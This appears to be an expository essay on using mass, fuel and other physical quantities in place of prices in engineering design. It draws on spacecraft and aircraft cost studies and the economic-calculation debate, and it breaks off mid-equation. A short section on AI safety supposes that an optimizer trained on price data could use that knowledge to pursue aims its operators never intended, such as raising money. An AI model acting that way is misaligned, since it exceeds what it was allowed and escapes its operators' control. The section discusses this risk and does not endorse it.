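# Physical Quantities in Place of Prices in Engineering Design

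## What a price does in a design calculation, and what can stand in for it

Engineering design means choosing one thing to build out of the many that would work. A shelf bracket can be steel or aluminium, thick or thin, one piece or four, and most of these brackets will hold up the shelf. An engineer needs a measure to choose among them, and in commerce the usual measure is money, so the best design is the cheapest one that does the job. In practice engineers often minimise something else. Aircraft designers cut weight, chip designers cut the area of silicon, and people who plan assembly lines cut the number of parts. A quantity like this, measured in kilograms, joules or square millimetres, is a physical proxy when it is used in place of a money cost.

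Designers have good practical reasons to use physical quantities in place of prices. A designer can work out the mass of a part from its drawing and the density of the metal, but its cost depends on the supplier, the size of the order, the year, and other things the design team may not know yet. A few political movements went much further and proposed that whole economies should keep their accounts in energy or some other physical unit. How well a physical quantity can replace a price depends on the price's role in the calculation.

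### Objectives, constraints and the Pareto front

Joaquim Martins and Andrew Ning's textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) describes the standard form of a design problem. The designer has some numbers to vary, such as a thickness or a wing span. Constraints are the conditions a design must meet, and the designs that meet all of them make up the feasible region. The objective function gives the single number that an optimizer tries to minimize or maximize. A design optimizer is software, learned or not, that searches the feasible region for the design with the best value of that number.

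A worked case from materials engineering shows how far one can get with no prices at all. Ashby (2000), in *Multi-Objective Optimization in Material Design and Selection*, considers a flat panel of length ℓ and width b that has to carry a load without bending too far. The thickness t is free. The panel's mass is

m = ℓ · b · t · ρ

where ρ is the density of the material. A thinner panel is lighter, but its stiffness S has to reach a given value, and

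S = C₁ · E · b · t³ / (12 · ℓ³)

where E is Young's modulus (how strongly the material resists stretching) and C₁ is a constant for the way the load spreads over the panel. Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

m = (12 · S · b² / C₁)^(1/3) · ℓ² · (ρ / E^(1/3))

The job fixes everything except the last bracket, so the lightest panel is made of the material with the lowest ρ/E^(1/3), which anyone can work out from a table of material properties. Ashby's figures are 0.27 for a grade of beryllium, 0.69 for a common aluminium alloy and 1.31 for nodular cast iron. To compare material costs, Ashby multiplies each figure by the price per kilogram, which reverses the order, giving 0.33 for the iron, 0.66 for the aluminium and 67.5 for the beryllium. The beryllium panel weighs about a fifth as much as the iron one, but its material costs about 200 times as much.

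Even when two measures rank designs differently, as they do here, some designs can be ruled out. A titanium alloy panel is both heavier and more expensive than the aluminium one, so there is no reason to choose it for this job. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Iron, aluminium and beryllium are all on the front in this comparison.

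The Pareto front shortens the list of designs but doesn't identify the best one, and neither does setting limits. *AAM VDD Framework for Competitive Aviation Markets* points out that aircraft requirements such as a maximum cost and a maximum weight define a range of satisfactory designs but leave open which is best. In their chapter *Multiobjective Optimization*, Martins and Ning say that an engineer who picks one design off the front has indirectly chosen a single objective, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Ashby writes the objective down as a value function V, which adds the cost in money to the mass multiplied by a factor in £/kg. The best design is the one with the lowest V.

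### The two jobs of a price

That factor does the first job of prices in a design calculation, which is to let designers add quantities of different kinds. The economist Ludwig von Mises based an argument against central planning on this need for prices. In *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation Under Socialism*, a chapter of the 1949 book *Human Action*, a director wants to build a house and receives several plans from architects, each with its own quantities of materials, kinds of labour, building time and expected life. Without prices, the director has no common unit for these items and cannot rank the plans by arithmetic, however accurate they are. Mises calls calculation in kind worthless because nobody can add or subtract quantities of different kinds.

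A physical quantity can replace money as the common denominator. Suppose each kilogram on board a vehicle costs $50 over the vehicle's life and each watt of power costs $10. A design's cost in dollars is then 50 times its kilograms plus 10 times its watts. Dividing by 50 gives an equivalent in kilograms, equal to the design's kilograms plus 0.2 times its watts. Both versions rank designs the same way because, as Martins and Ning note, multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change which design is best. The 0.2 is an exchange rate, a factor that converts one physical quantity into another. (Ashby's "exchange constants" mostly convert a physical quantity into money instead.) NASA's Equivalent System Mass uses the same method to convert the volume, power, cooling and crew time of life-support equipment into kilograms.

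The 0.2 here came from two prices, but such a figure can sometimes come from physics instead. In one of Ashby's cases, a designer wants a material that is both stiff for its weight and good at damping vibration, and can use a technical model of the vibration to work out how much of one property to give up for the other. This works because both properties serve the same physical purpose, whereas titanium and a welder's time do not.

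A price also conveys information about scarcity that the designer cannot observe. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the example of tin. When a new use for tin appears or a source of supply fails, the price rises. Users of tin cut back without needing to know which of these happened, demand for substitutes increases, and the adjustment spreads through people who mostly never hear of the original cause. Hayek argues more generally that even a single mind planning a small economy would have to attach to each scarce resource an index that "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing". A physical proxy based only on the properties of tin therefore cannot show that a mine has closed.

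Hayek also holds that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", which implies that designers could keep using one good set of exchange rates for as long as relative scarcities stayed the same. Mises asks what use the prices of 1900 would be to a planner in 1949, and physical exchange rates go out of date in the same way. How quickly they do so depends on the industry. Whether enough computing power could replace the market in setting such rates is still disputed. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reopened the debate over Mises's argument on that ground.

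### Predictor, objective, unit of account

People use physical quantities in three ways that are easy to confuse, and they often cite evidence for one use to defend another.

A physical quantity can predict cost. Before a spacecraft exists, an estimator can fit a curve to the masses and costs of earlier spacecraft and read off a likely cost for the new one. The formula for this curve is called a cost estimating relationship, and mass is its most common input. The method only requires the new project to resemble the earlier ones, and it doesn't involve minimising anything.

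A physical quantity can be an objective, the value the optimizer minimizes. *Objectives*, a page of user documentation from the engineering-software company Altair, gives minimum mass as its common example. Chip designers target power, performance and area (PPA), although the buyer of a server ultimately pays the total cost of ownership, which covers hardware, electricity and buildings. A quantity must meet a much stricter standard as an objective than as a predictor. It has to correctly rank the candidate designs for one particular job, including unusual ones that no earlier project tried.

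A physical quantity can also be a unit of account, in which a whole economy records what everything is worth. Examples include proposals to issue energy certificates in place of money, and the use of embodied energy (all the energy used, directly and through suppliers, to produce a good) as a measure of a good's real cost. Such a unit has to provide a way to rank the uses of all resources against one another. Mises rejects the labour-hour because it leaves out scarce natural materials and treats different qualities of work as equal. Any other single unit will face a similar objection about whatever it leaves out.

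### Three brackets

In this invented example, three brackets carry the same load and fit the same holes. The titanium one weighs 1.0 kg and costs $90, the aluminium one weighs 1.6 kg and costs $40, and the steel one weighs 2.5 kg and costs $25. The bracket goes into a vehicle, and each kilogram on board costs the operator money over the vehicle's life in fuel or lost payload. The purchase price plus this carrying cost is a simple version of life-cycle cost, the total cost of developing, building, operating and disposing of a system.

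| Carrying cost per kg | Titanium | Aluminium | Steel | Cheapest | Cost penalty of choosing minimum mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $90 | $40 | $25 | Steel | 260% |
| $5 | $95 | $48 | $37.50 | Steel | 153% |
| $50 | $140 | $120 | $150 | Aluminium | 17% |
| $200 | $290 | $360 | $525 | Titanium | 0% |

An optimizer told to minimise mass selects titanium in every row, since the masses never change. The last column gives its cost penalty, which is how much more the design chosen by a physical proxy costs than the cheapest design that meets the same requirements:

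cost penalty = (cost of the proxy's choice − cost of the cheapest feasible design) / cost of the cheapest feasible design × 100%

At $50 per kilogram, the penalty is (140 − 120)/120, or about 17%. It is never negative, because no feasible design costs less than the cheapest one.

Each changeover point is the price per kilogram saved by moving to the lighter material. Moving from aluminium to titanium costs $50 more and saves 0.6 kg, or about $83 per kilogram, so titanium is worth buying only where carrying a kilogram costs more than that. Moving from steel to aluminium costs $15 more and saves 0.9 kg, or about $17 per kilogram, so aluminium is the best choice where carrying a kilogram costs between $17 and $83.

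Purchase price can also mislead, because it is a stand-in for life-cycle cost, the measure that matters. A buyer who looks only at purchase price chooses steel in every row, which makes the life-cycle cost 25% higher than necessary at a carrying cost of $50 per kilogram and 81% higher at $200. At those carrying costs, in this example, minimum mass is the better guide.

Hayek's example of tin, whose users respond to a higher price without needing to know why it rose, also applies to titanium. Suppose carrying a kilogram costs $100, and the total cost of buying and carrying a bracket is $190 in titanium and $200 in aluminium. The titanium bracket is lighter, so minimising mass also minimises total cost. If a smelter then closes and the price of the titanium bracket rises from $90 to $150, its total cost becomes $250 and aluminium is the right choice. An optimiser that minimises mass will still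 select titanium, at a total cost 25% higher than aluminium's, because the masses it compares haven't changed.

The cost of carrying a kilogram depends heavily on the vehicle. Ashby put the value of saving one, at the turn of the century, at £0.50 to £1.50 in a family car, £5 to £10 in a truck, £100 to £500 in a civil aircraft and £3,000 to £10,000 in a space vehicle. The figure for cars is the value of the fuel saved, and for trucks and aircraft it is the value of the extra payload. A car maker will pay far more than usual to lose a kilogram if it is about to miss a legal target for fleet fuel consumption, and so will an engine maker whose contract promises a power-to-weight ratio that the engine does not yet reach. Launch prices have also changed. *Space Postman and ATLAS* (2026) uses a rideshare price of about $7,000 per kilogram beyond a 50-kilogram base package, while *Towards a future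 space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) gives $200 or less per kilogram as a plausible customer price by the mid-2030s.

Real materials show the same pattern as the brackets. For a panel of given strength, Ashby finds that low-alloy steel is the best choice when saving a kilogram is worth £0.50, and a titanium alloy is best when it is worth £500. Beryllium is again the lightest material on the list, so minimising mass gives the wrong choice at both values. At £500 the beryllium panel scores 75.0 against titanium's 72.8 (lower is better), which is 3% worse. At £0.50 it scores 25.1 against 0.20 for the steel, roughly 125 times as much.

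### When minimum mass is also minimum cost

Minimizing a physical quantity such as weight selects the same design as minimizing cost if cost rises with that quantity across all feasible designs. This condition is stronger than necessary, because only the lightest design has to be the cheapest. But an engineer without cost figures cannot check whether it is, and in practice relies on the general tendency of cost to rise with weight.

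Splitting the cost into parts shows when the tendency is safe. Write the cost of a design as

C = λ·m + r

where λ is the cost that comes with each kilogram, m is the mass, and r is everything else. Call the lightest design L and the cheapest one B. Then

C(L) − C(B) = λ·(m_L − m_B) + (r_L − r_B)

Since L is the lightest, the first term is zero or negative, so the overspend from choosing L cannot exceed r_L − r_B, the difference in all the other costs. At $7,000 per kilogram, the titanium bracket's total cost is $7,090, and purchase prices among the three brackets differ by at most $65. Minimising mass would therefore overspend by less than 1%, and an engineer could know this without knowing each bracket's purchase price.

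As a rule of thumb, therefore, a proxy works when one resource dominates cost, or more precisely, when it dominates the differences in cost between designs. A radio that is identical in every version of a satellite may account for half the cost, but it does not affect which version is cheapest, because it adds the same amount to each. Conversely, mass may account for most of the cost of every candidate, but if the candidates all weigh nearly the same, the small remainder determines which is cheapest, and minimising mass is close to picking at random.

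The condition also holds only for a particular set of feasible designs, and a wider search can break it. A fourth invented bracket, made of beryllium, weighs 0.8 kg and costs $900. It saves 0.2 kg over titanium for an extra $810, or $4,050 per kilogram saved. That is worth paying at a launch price of $7,000 per kilogram. At $200 per kilogram, the beryllium bracket comes to $1,060 against $290 for titanium, a penalty of 266%, although minimum mass gave the right answer before beryllium was an option. A human team might never have drawn the beryllium bracket, but optimizers do find such designs. Martins and Ning warn that an optimizer tends to exploit any weakness in the engineer's formulation of the problem, and they give minimum vehicle weight as an objective that can lead to a vehicle too expensive to manufacture.

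Looser mass limits may soon change spacecraft design on a large scale. *Accelerating astrophysics with the SpaceX Starship* predicts that they will let designers use simpler and heavier components, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Watch This Space* suggests that a set of Mars satellites estimated at about $1 billion could cost $200 million if designers could use cheaper, heavier materials.

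### Why a good predictor can be a bad objective

The evidence that people most often offer for minimising mass is that mass and cost go together across past projects. They do, and Edwin Dean (1989), in *Parametric Cost Analysis*, then at NASA's Langley Research Center, describes how estimators use the fact. In the simplest version they fit a straight line to the logarithms:

ln(cost) = a₀ + a₁ · ln(mass)

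A line like this can fit very well and still not help a designer choose between brackets. Suppose past products have masses from 10 kg to 10,000 kg and cost between $10 and $90 per kilogram, the range of purchase prices in the bracket example. If mass and cost per kilogram are independent and each is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between log mass and log total cost is about 0.95, almost entirely because big things cost more than small things. Among brackets that hold up the same load, the relation is reversed, with the lightest bracket having the highest purchase price and the heaviest the lowest. A designer working on one product is always in this second situation, because the size of the job is already settled.

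In *Reduce Cost by Reducing Weight?*, a note from the mid-1990s, Dean recalls asking an engineer how he would reduce the cost of a system. The engineer said he would reduce its weight. Dean thinks the fitted line did engineers "a great disservice" because a₀, which looks like a constant, represents complexity and changes with the material and the number of parts. Composite structures have their own line, parallel to the aluminium line and well above it. An engineer who replaces aluminium with composite saves a little through the lower weight, but the move to the higher line usually makes the structure more expensive overall. Reducing the number of parts brings the lines closer together, though perhaps not close enough for the change of material to save money.

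The same thing happens between the subsystems of one aircraft. In Dean's deliberately oversimplified figures, each unit of weight costs 1 in the structure, 10 in the engines and 25 in the avionics (the on-board electronics). Removing ten units of weight from the structure and adding one unit of avionics to control the flimsier airframe makes the aircraft nine units lighter but raises its cost by 15.

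Industry data support the point about composites. *New Processes for the Estimation of Military Airframe Costs* (Younossi, Kennedy and Graser, 2001), a RAND survey of military airframe makers, found that composite parts took more labour hours per pound than aluminium parts in every category of labour, often by as much as 60 to 80%. At those rates, a composite part must be 38 to 44% lighter than the aluminium one to take no more labour, and its raw material also costs more. The survey found a smaller gap than historical data had suggested, so the comparison can change over time. On airliners, according to the National Academies, the fuel saved by lighter composites did not cover their extra cost until manufacturing became cheaper in the 1990s (r fell) and actual and expected fuel prices rose (λ rose).

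Webb (1993), in *Cost and Weight*, a paper for a society of weight engineers, argues that critics of weight-based estimating mostly misunderstand it. In Webb's view, a cost estimating relationship can handle a trade of weight against cost, provided that the estimator compares designs of equal performance and adjusts the formula whenever the material or the process changes. That seems right, and it supports the point about objectives, because an optimizer minimising bare mass lacks the information needed to make those adjustments.

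### The interest from AI safety

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, have their own reason to care how far physical quantities can replace prices. A learned design optimizer that trains on prices, sales and supply contracts will learn much about how economies work. That knowledge could also help a system pursue aims its operators never intended, for instance by raising money or finding a supplier under pressure. A system trained only on kilograms, joules and millimetres might learn less of this and still be useful as an engineer. The brackets begin to show the difficulty. Without a carrying cost, the optimizer cannot tell that aluminium is the right choice, but anyone who enters "$50 per kilogram" gives it a small fact about fuel and freight.

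## Mass as a predictor of cost in aerospace

NASA often has to estimate the cost of a spacecraft long before anyone has designed it. The usual lead is 10 to 15 years, according to Cyr (1988) in *Cost Estimating Methods for Advanced Space Systems*. Estimators have no suppliers' quotes to add up at that stage, so they rely on a cost estimating relationship that takes the expected mass as its input.

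### Building the formula

Estimators start from finished projects, many of which turn out to be unusable. The US military keeps a cost database of 122 satellite programmes from 1970 to 2017. Candella, Ritschel and colleagues, in *Informing Data Selection for Satellite Subsystems Cost Estimating Relationships*, could use only 73. They dropped 27 because the records were unreliable, 20 because the cost of the satellite bus (the body that powers and steers the satellite) was missing, and two because the bus cost had no breakdown.

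Estimators then have to make the remaining projects comparable. They convert every cost into the dollars of one year, 2016 in this database, and use the average cost per satellite so that the total for a long production run isn't treated as the cost of one satellite. Differences in bookkeeping are harder to remove. For example, some projects count the backing of a solar panel as part of the power system, while others count it as structure. Broder, Mahr and colleagues note in *Review of Three Small-Satellite Cost Models* that an estimator can usually move the mass to the right heading but can't always move the cost.

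Next comes the fit. Estimators usually use the straight line between logarithms that Dean described, which can also be written as a power law, cost = a × mass^b. Mahr, Tu and Gupta (2020), in *Development of the Small Satellite Cost Model 2019 (SSCM19)*, explain how the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US government, does this for satellites under 1,000 kg. They measure each miss as a percentage, because a $10 million miss matters far more on a $20 million satellite than on a $500 million one. The fit makes this sum, taken over all the past projects, as small as possible:

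Σ (actual cost / predicted cost − 1)²

The estimator then reports how far the formula's predictions were from the actual costs. Mahr and colleagues aim for a typical error of 30% or less and an R² of at least 0.70, but treat neither as a hard limit. R² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely predicted costs track actual ones. The reported error applies only to projects like those in the data. If the past subsystems weighed between 5 and 50 kg, the formula is less reliable for one that weighs 80 kg. The Aerospace Corporation looked for a way to calculate how much less reliable it is, but didn't find one.

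### A NASA formula at 1,000 kg and 500 kg

NASA's Johnson Space Center developed the Advanced Missions Cost Model for concepts so early that almost no detail exists. Jones (2003), in *Equivalent Mass versus Life Cycle Cost for Life Support Technology Selection*, gives its inputs as mass, quantity, type of mission, hardware generation and difficulty. For a single first-generation system of average difficulty on a crewed planetary mission, it reduces to

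cost = 10.59 × M^0.66

where M is the dry mass (the mass without propellant) in kilograms, and the cost covers development and production in millions of 1999 dollars.

The predicted cost is about $1,011 million at 1,000 kg, where M^0.66 is 95.5, and about $640 million at 500 kg, where M^0.66 is 60.4. Halving the mass therefore cuts the predicted cost by 37% but raises the cost per kilogram from $1.01 million to $1.28 million.

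If cost scaled with mass to the power of 1, half the mass would mean half the cost. With an exponent of 0.66, each 1% of extra mass adds about 0.66% to the cost, so large systems cost less per kilogram than small ones. A plausible reason is that some of the work, such as management and design reviews, grows little with hardware size.

The other inputs have large effects on the estimate. A second unit raises the total by only 50%, and a second-generation design costs 78% as much as a new one. A very difficult development triples the estimate and a very easy one cuts it to a third, so going from very easy to very difficult raises the estimate as much as multiplying the mass by roughly 30. Jones estimates that four 100-kilogram units for a space habitat, with a second-generation design and very easy development, would cost about $40 million, or $100,000 per kilogram. One new 100-kilogram system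 of average difficulty for a crewed planetary mission comes to $221 million, which is 22 times as much per kilogram.

### Why estimators start with mass

Hamaker (1994), in *Cost and Weight Relationships for Space Flight Hardware*, gives two reasons for the popularity of dry weight. Launch vehicles can lift only so much, so project teams work out weight before almost anything else. Weight is also a fairly reliable predictor of cost. Jones adds that mass is a more objective quantity than cost. NASA (2014) recommended the weight-based mode of its main estimating tool, the NASA/Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM), for the stage when an analyst may have only a list of the project's elements and their masses. Mass also determines the cost of launch, as *Estimating the Life Cycle Cost of Space Systems* points out.

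Estimators can also run the relationship backwards. Sukley (2024), in *Spacecraft Design to a Cost Target*, describes a spreadsheet tool from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that starts with money and ends with kilograms. Suppose NASA invites proposals for a mission and sets a cap on cost. The tool subtracts the instruments, the launch and the operations from the cap, then uses the spending of comparable past missions to work out how much of the rest should go to the spacecraft. A formula of the form

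mass = A × cost^B

fitted to earlier spacecraft turns that sum into a mass. The tool has six such formulas for different kinds of spacecraft, drawn from 63 past observations in all. Its result is a range, from which it takes a target that leaves a 30% margin, since spacecraft usually gain weight between the first estimate and launch.

Goddard picked mass partly because engineers already work to a mass limit set by the launcher. The cost target only tightens that limit, and the team learns that a design is likely to be unaffordable before it starts drawing. Sukley states that the relationship "does not need to be causal". That is fine for an early warning, but less safe once the limit constrains the design. A team that is 50 kg over can leave out an instrument, which probably saves money, or switch to lighter, more expensive materials, which probably doesn't. Either change meets the limit,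 but the second produces a spacecraft unlike those used to derive the formula.

### Small satellites that broke the formulas

From the late 1980s, space agencies and companies began to build small satellites with off-the-shelf hardware and software, accept more risk, and cut back on oversight and reporting. Weight-based formulas fitted to large satellites substantially overestimated the cost of these programmes ("drastically", according to the Aerospace Corporation's page for its *Small Satellite Cost Model*). Adjusting for the satellites' smaller size did not help, because the formulas already accounted for size.

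Broder and colleagues report that analysts at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, applied a cost model fitted to operational satellites to satellites built to demonstrate new technology. The model overestimated their cost, with an average error of −79%. The estimates were nearly twice the actual cost if that error is a percentage of the actual cost, or about five times the actual cost if it is a percentage of the estimate.

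The analysts found that hardware for the largest demonstration satellites cost about as much as hardware for operational satellites of the same size. Their savings came from systems engineering, testing and programme management, where every demonstration satellite cost much less than the operational ones. An estimator who knew the mass exactly would still have missed these savings, because they depend on how an organisation runs a project. In *Improving Space Project Cost Estimating with Engineering Management Variables*, Hamaker likewise found statistical signs that management affects cost separately from the hardware's technical features.

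The Aerospace Corporation developed new formulas fitted only to small satellites, and later separated out those of 100 kg or less, which followed a different trend. Mahr and colleagues state that their model does not apply to CubeSats, which are tiny satellites built in standard sizes. Size may not be the best way to group the data, however. Candella and colleagues found that the division of bus cost among subsystems such as power and propulsion depended more on mission and orbit than on size. They advise estimators to group past satellites by mission and orbit first.

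### Adding heritage and readiness

A formula with mass as its only input gives two designs of equal mass the same cost, so it can't help designers choose between them. Early versions of NAFCOM, the NASA/Air Force Cost Model, had this weakness. In 2002 NASA began adding inputs such as heritage (how much of the design has flown before) and technology readiness (how far a technology has been tested, rated on a NASA scale). By 2014 the model used data from more than 155 past projects and offered both a weight-based mode and one with several inputs.

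In *The Dangers of Parametrics*, Prince plots the cost of one type of spacecraft subsystem against its mass for 65 past cases, and mass alone gives an R² of 0.52. Prince then sorts the cases by judgement into eight categories of "new design", from 5% to 100% new, and fits cost to both mass and new design, which raises R² to 0.92. In the new formula, a wholly new subsystem costs about 58 times as much as one of the same mass that is 5% new.

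Prince presents this apparently large improvement as a warning. Using different percentages for the eight categories gives almost the same R², so the good fit is no evidence that the percentages are right. The person who rates the old projects usually knows what they cost, and can easily remember an expensive one as having been very new. The cost of a future spacecraft isn't known when it is rated, and optimism affects the rating. Prince thinks much of the gain comes from "modeling the noise". In 2002, as NASA was adding readiness to NAFCOM, the Aerospace Corporation dropped the readiness scale from its own calculation of cost risk because it considered the ratings too subjective for such an exact-looking result.

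Mass is an objective input, and by itself it explains about half of the variation in Prince's data. A second input may explain most of the rest, but its usefulness depends on how accurately estimators can judge it in advance.

### Telescopes and the choice of variable

How well mass predicts the cost of space telescopes can depend heavily on a handful of projects. In *Cost Modeling for Space Optical Telescope Assemblies*, Stahl and Henrichs fitted the cost of the telescope, without its instruments or spacecraft, first to its mass and then to the diameter of its main mirror. They ran each fit with and without SOFIA, because it flew on a Boeing 747 and never went to space.

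| Input | Telescopes | Exponent | Share of cost variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, with SOFIA | 12 | 0.97 | 56% |
| Mass, without SOFIA | 11 | 1.1 | 96% |
| Diameter, with SOFIA | 15 | 1.75 | 67% |
| Diameter, without SOFIA | 14 | 1.8 | 67% |

In the table, mass predicts cost much better than diameter when SOFIA is excluded, but Stahl and Henrichs still reject mass as a predictor. SOFIA has about the same mirror size and mass as the Hubble Space Telescope but cost far less, because an aircraft can easily carry a heavy telescope and SOFIA's designers did not have to pay for lightness. Mass predicted cost well for the other eleven telescopes because their designers had all faced similar limits.

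The comparison between Hubble and its successor, the James Webb Space Telescope, is also evidence against mass as a predictor of cost. In the slides that accompany the paper, which use revised data, the two telescope assemblies have the same mass, but Webb's cost twice as much. Hubble's complete spacecraft is twice as heavy as Webb's but cost half as much.

Stahl and Henrichs prefer to predict cost from a telescope's diameter and the shortest wavelength at which it gives its sharpest possible image. Together these explain 98% of the variation in cost across 12 telescopes, though I'd be slow to trust such a close fit with so few telescopes. The estimated effect of diameter also varies between models. Their version with three inputs gives diameter an exponent of 1.7, while an older model by Horak, fitted to different telescopes, gives 0.7. Doubling the diameter therefore multiplies the cost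 by 3.2 in the first model and by 1.6 in the second.

### What happens when a designer removes a kilogram

As with the brackets, a fit of cost to mass across different projects poorly predicts how the cost of one product will change if it is made lighter. Prince calls confusing correlation with causation the first "sin" of cost modelling, and would like estimators to stop calling mass a "cost driver", because the term suggests that a manager can control cost by controlling mass.

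One of the formulas that Broder and colleagues list makes the confusion easy to see. It predicts the cost of a satellite's software from the weight of its radio and data-handling hardware:

software cost = 16.8 × W^1.18

with W in pounds and the cost in thousands of 2006 dollars. For 100 pounds of hardware it gives $3.8 million, and for 50 pounds $1.7 million. The prediction is reasonable, because satellites with a lot of communications equipment tend to need a lot of code. But nobody could save $2 million of programming by putting the same radio in a lighter box.

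Jones gives the example of a pump that costs $1,000, weighs 10 kg and has to go somewhere so remote that shipping costs $100,000 per kilogram. If engineers cut its mass to 4 kg, the shipping bill falls from $1 million to $400,000, so the project saves money as long as the new pump costs less than about $600,000. The pump's own cost could therefore rise several hundredfold while its mass falls by 60%, whereas a cost formula with the exponent 0.66 would have predicted a 45% fall in cost. The saving on freight justifies the lighter pump despite its higher development budget, and freight is also why NASA could assess life-support equipment with a measure like Equivalent System Mass.

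Stahl and Henrichs conclude that adding mass to a telescope reduces its cost if everything else is held constant. Heavier telescopes still cost more across the whole data set because they are mostly bigger. Dean found that launch vehicles able to put the same payload into orbit had similar costs even when their technologies were very different, and suspected that the energy needed to reach orbit accounted for most of the cost. If so, the payload and orbit largely determine a vehicle's cost, and a lighter design changes it little.

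### Prices inside the coefficients

NASA's formula takes mass in kilograms, but its coefficient, 10.59, is in millions of 1999 dollars. Anyone who uses it today has to correct for inflation. The Small Satellite Cost Model comes with NASA and Air Force inflation tables that run to 2039, and its developers refit its formulas every few years as new satellites fly. The two or three constants in such a formula summarize decades of wages, contracts and purchases.

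By Jones's figures, hardware for crewed missions in low Earth orbit typically cost $50,000 to $150,000 per kilogram to develop, and hardware for a planetary mission cost about $500,000 per kilogram. Jones attributes the gap partly to stricter performance and reliability requirements, but more to the cost of getting each kilogram to its destination, which made it worth spending heavily on lighter designs. The high cost per kilogram in the planetary formula therefore partly reflects how expensive launches used to be.

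Cheap reusable rockets weaken the link between a spacecraft's mass and its cost. NASA's formula predicts that doubling a system's mass raises its cost by 58%, but the Mars satellites that the Federation of American Scientists considered could be cheaper if they were heavier. A formula fitted to spacecraft built when launches were expensive would predict higher costs for the heavier designs that cheap launches have made attractive.

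Some customers, however, pay a fixed price per launch rather than a price per kilogram. US national security launches are contracted this way, and Sousa (2025) puts their average cost at about $201 million in 2012 dollars, across a programme of 246 launches. The average depends on the weight and volume of the payloads, since heavier ones need larger rockets. Trimming a few kilograms from a satellite in that programme saves nothing on launch unless the satellite then fits on a cheaper rocket.

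## Weight and fuel as the quantities to minimise in aircraft and rockets

Aircraft designers who minimise weight can choose empty weight, which excludes fuel and payload, or take-off weight, which includes both. Many designers instead minimise the fuel burned on a typical flight. Johnson (1989), in *Optimizing Conceptual Aircraft Designs for Minimum Life Cycle Cost*, reported that engineers working on early concepts generally used one of these three quantities to approximate minimum cost. By the usual estimate, decisions made at the concept stage determine 70 to 80% of an aircraft's life-cycle cost, although the project has spent very little money by then.

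The three quantities do not lead to the same aircraft. In *Regularized infill criteria for multi-objective Bayesian optimization with application to aircraft design* (2025), minimising fuel burn gives an airliner a long, slender wing, which reduces drag but needs a heavier structure. Minimising empty weight gives the same airliner a compact, nearly triangular wing, which is light but flies less efficiently. Physics alone does not determine which is better, because that depends on how much extra fuel is worth burning to save a kilogram of metal.

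### One airliner, five objectives

Johnson, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, added a cost model to an existing aircraft design program and ran it on three airliners with 100, 200 and 500 seats and ranges of 1,000, 2,500 and 4,500 nautical miles, respectively. The optimiser could change the engine thrust, the take-off weight and the wing's area, thickness, sweep (how far it slants back) and aspect ratio (how long and thin it is). Johnson optimised the 200-seat aircraft for acquisition cost, take-off weight, life-cycle cost, operating cost and fuel.

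In that order, each objective produced a larger and more slender wing than the one before. The minimum-fuel aircraft was the heaviest at take-off and the most expensive to buy. The aircraft with the lowest acquisition cost also had the lowest empty weight, but it burned the most fuel. These two aircraft had much higher life-cycle costs than the other three. Minimising take-off weight kept life-cycle cost down far better, and the resulting aircraft was only slightly lighter and cheaper to buy than the one with the lowest life-cycle cost.

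Minimising take-off weight treats a pound of structure and a pound of fuel as equally important, which can be about right. Jet fuel weighs about 6.7 pounds a gallon, so at the 50 cents a gallon that Johnson assumed, a pound of fuel cost about 7.5 cents. An aircraft that burns an extra pound on each of, say, 10,000 flights uses about $750 of extra fuel. If an extra pound of structure also costs about $750 to build and maintain, the two pounds should count equally. At $2 a gallon the extra fuel costs about $3,000, so minimising take-off weight gives fuel a quarter of the importance it should have relative to structure.

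Johnson also ran the program with fuel at $2. The wing with the lowest operating cost was then nearly identical to the minimum-fuel wing, and the minimum-fuel aircraft, a poor choice at 50 cents, had a life-cycle cost close to the lowest. Minimising fuel gives the same wing at either price, but whether it is a good objective depends on the price.

The aircraft's expected life matters in a similar way. When Johnson cut it from 14 years to eight and raised the resale value, a low purchase price became more important than saving fuel, and the best wing had a lower aspect ratio. Johnson also gave the 200-seat aircraft a better aerofoil and smoother airflow over much of its surface. This greatly reduced its take-off weight, so a design chosen to minimise weight would include the technology whatever it cost. Life-cycle cost also fell, as long as the technology added less than about 30% to the related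 development, manufacturing and maintenance costs.

### Four engines or two

Johnson then optimised each airliner with two, three and four engines. The four-engined version was the lightest in every class, but it had the lowest life-cycle cost only for the largest aircraft.

| Airliner | Lightest version | Version with the lowest life-cycle cost | Cost penalty of choosing by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
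| 100 seats | Four engines, 86,705 lb, $114.50m | Two engines, 90,064 lb, $114.14m | 0.3% |
| 200 seats | Four engines, 201,616 lb, $173.11m | Two engines, 218,086 lb, $171.32m | 1.0% |
| 500 seats | Four engines, 753,658 lb, $395.40m | Four engines, 753,658 lb, $395.40m | 0% |

These designs all came from runs that minimised life-cycle cost, but Johnson got the same answers from runs that minimised take-off weight. Four engines save weight because a safety rule requires an airliner to be able to keep climbing if an engine fails during take-off. A twin then loses half its thrust, compared with a quarter for a four-engined aircraft, so it needs more thrust to start with. The 200-seat twin has about 69,000 pounds of thrust in total, against 57,500 for the four-engined version. But maintenance cost depends much more on the number of engines than on their size, and for the two smaller airliners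 a pair of large engines also costs less to buy than four small ones. On the 500-seat aircraft, the safety rule requires such large engines that a twin would cost 16% more over its life than the four-engined version.

The choice of objective therefore changes the design far more than it changes the cost. The 200-seat twin is 8% heavier at take-off than the four-engined version, burns 5% more fuel and has engines 2.4 times as powerful, yet its life-cycle cost is only 1% lower. Cost formulas of this kind cannot reliably detect a difference of 1%, especially as Johnson's airframe formulas use weight as an input. The argument about maintenance is easier to trust than the exact figure. Even so, 1% comes to $1.79 million per aircraft, or about $716 million over the 400 aircraft that Johnson assumed the manufacturer would build.

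For quantities that vary smoothly, such as wing area, there is a mathematical reason to expect small penalties. Near the cheapest design, cost behaves roughly like

C(x) ≈ C(x*) + ½ · k · (x − x*)²

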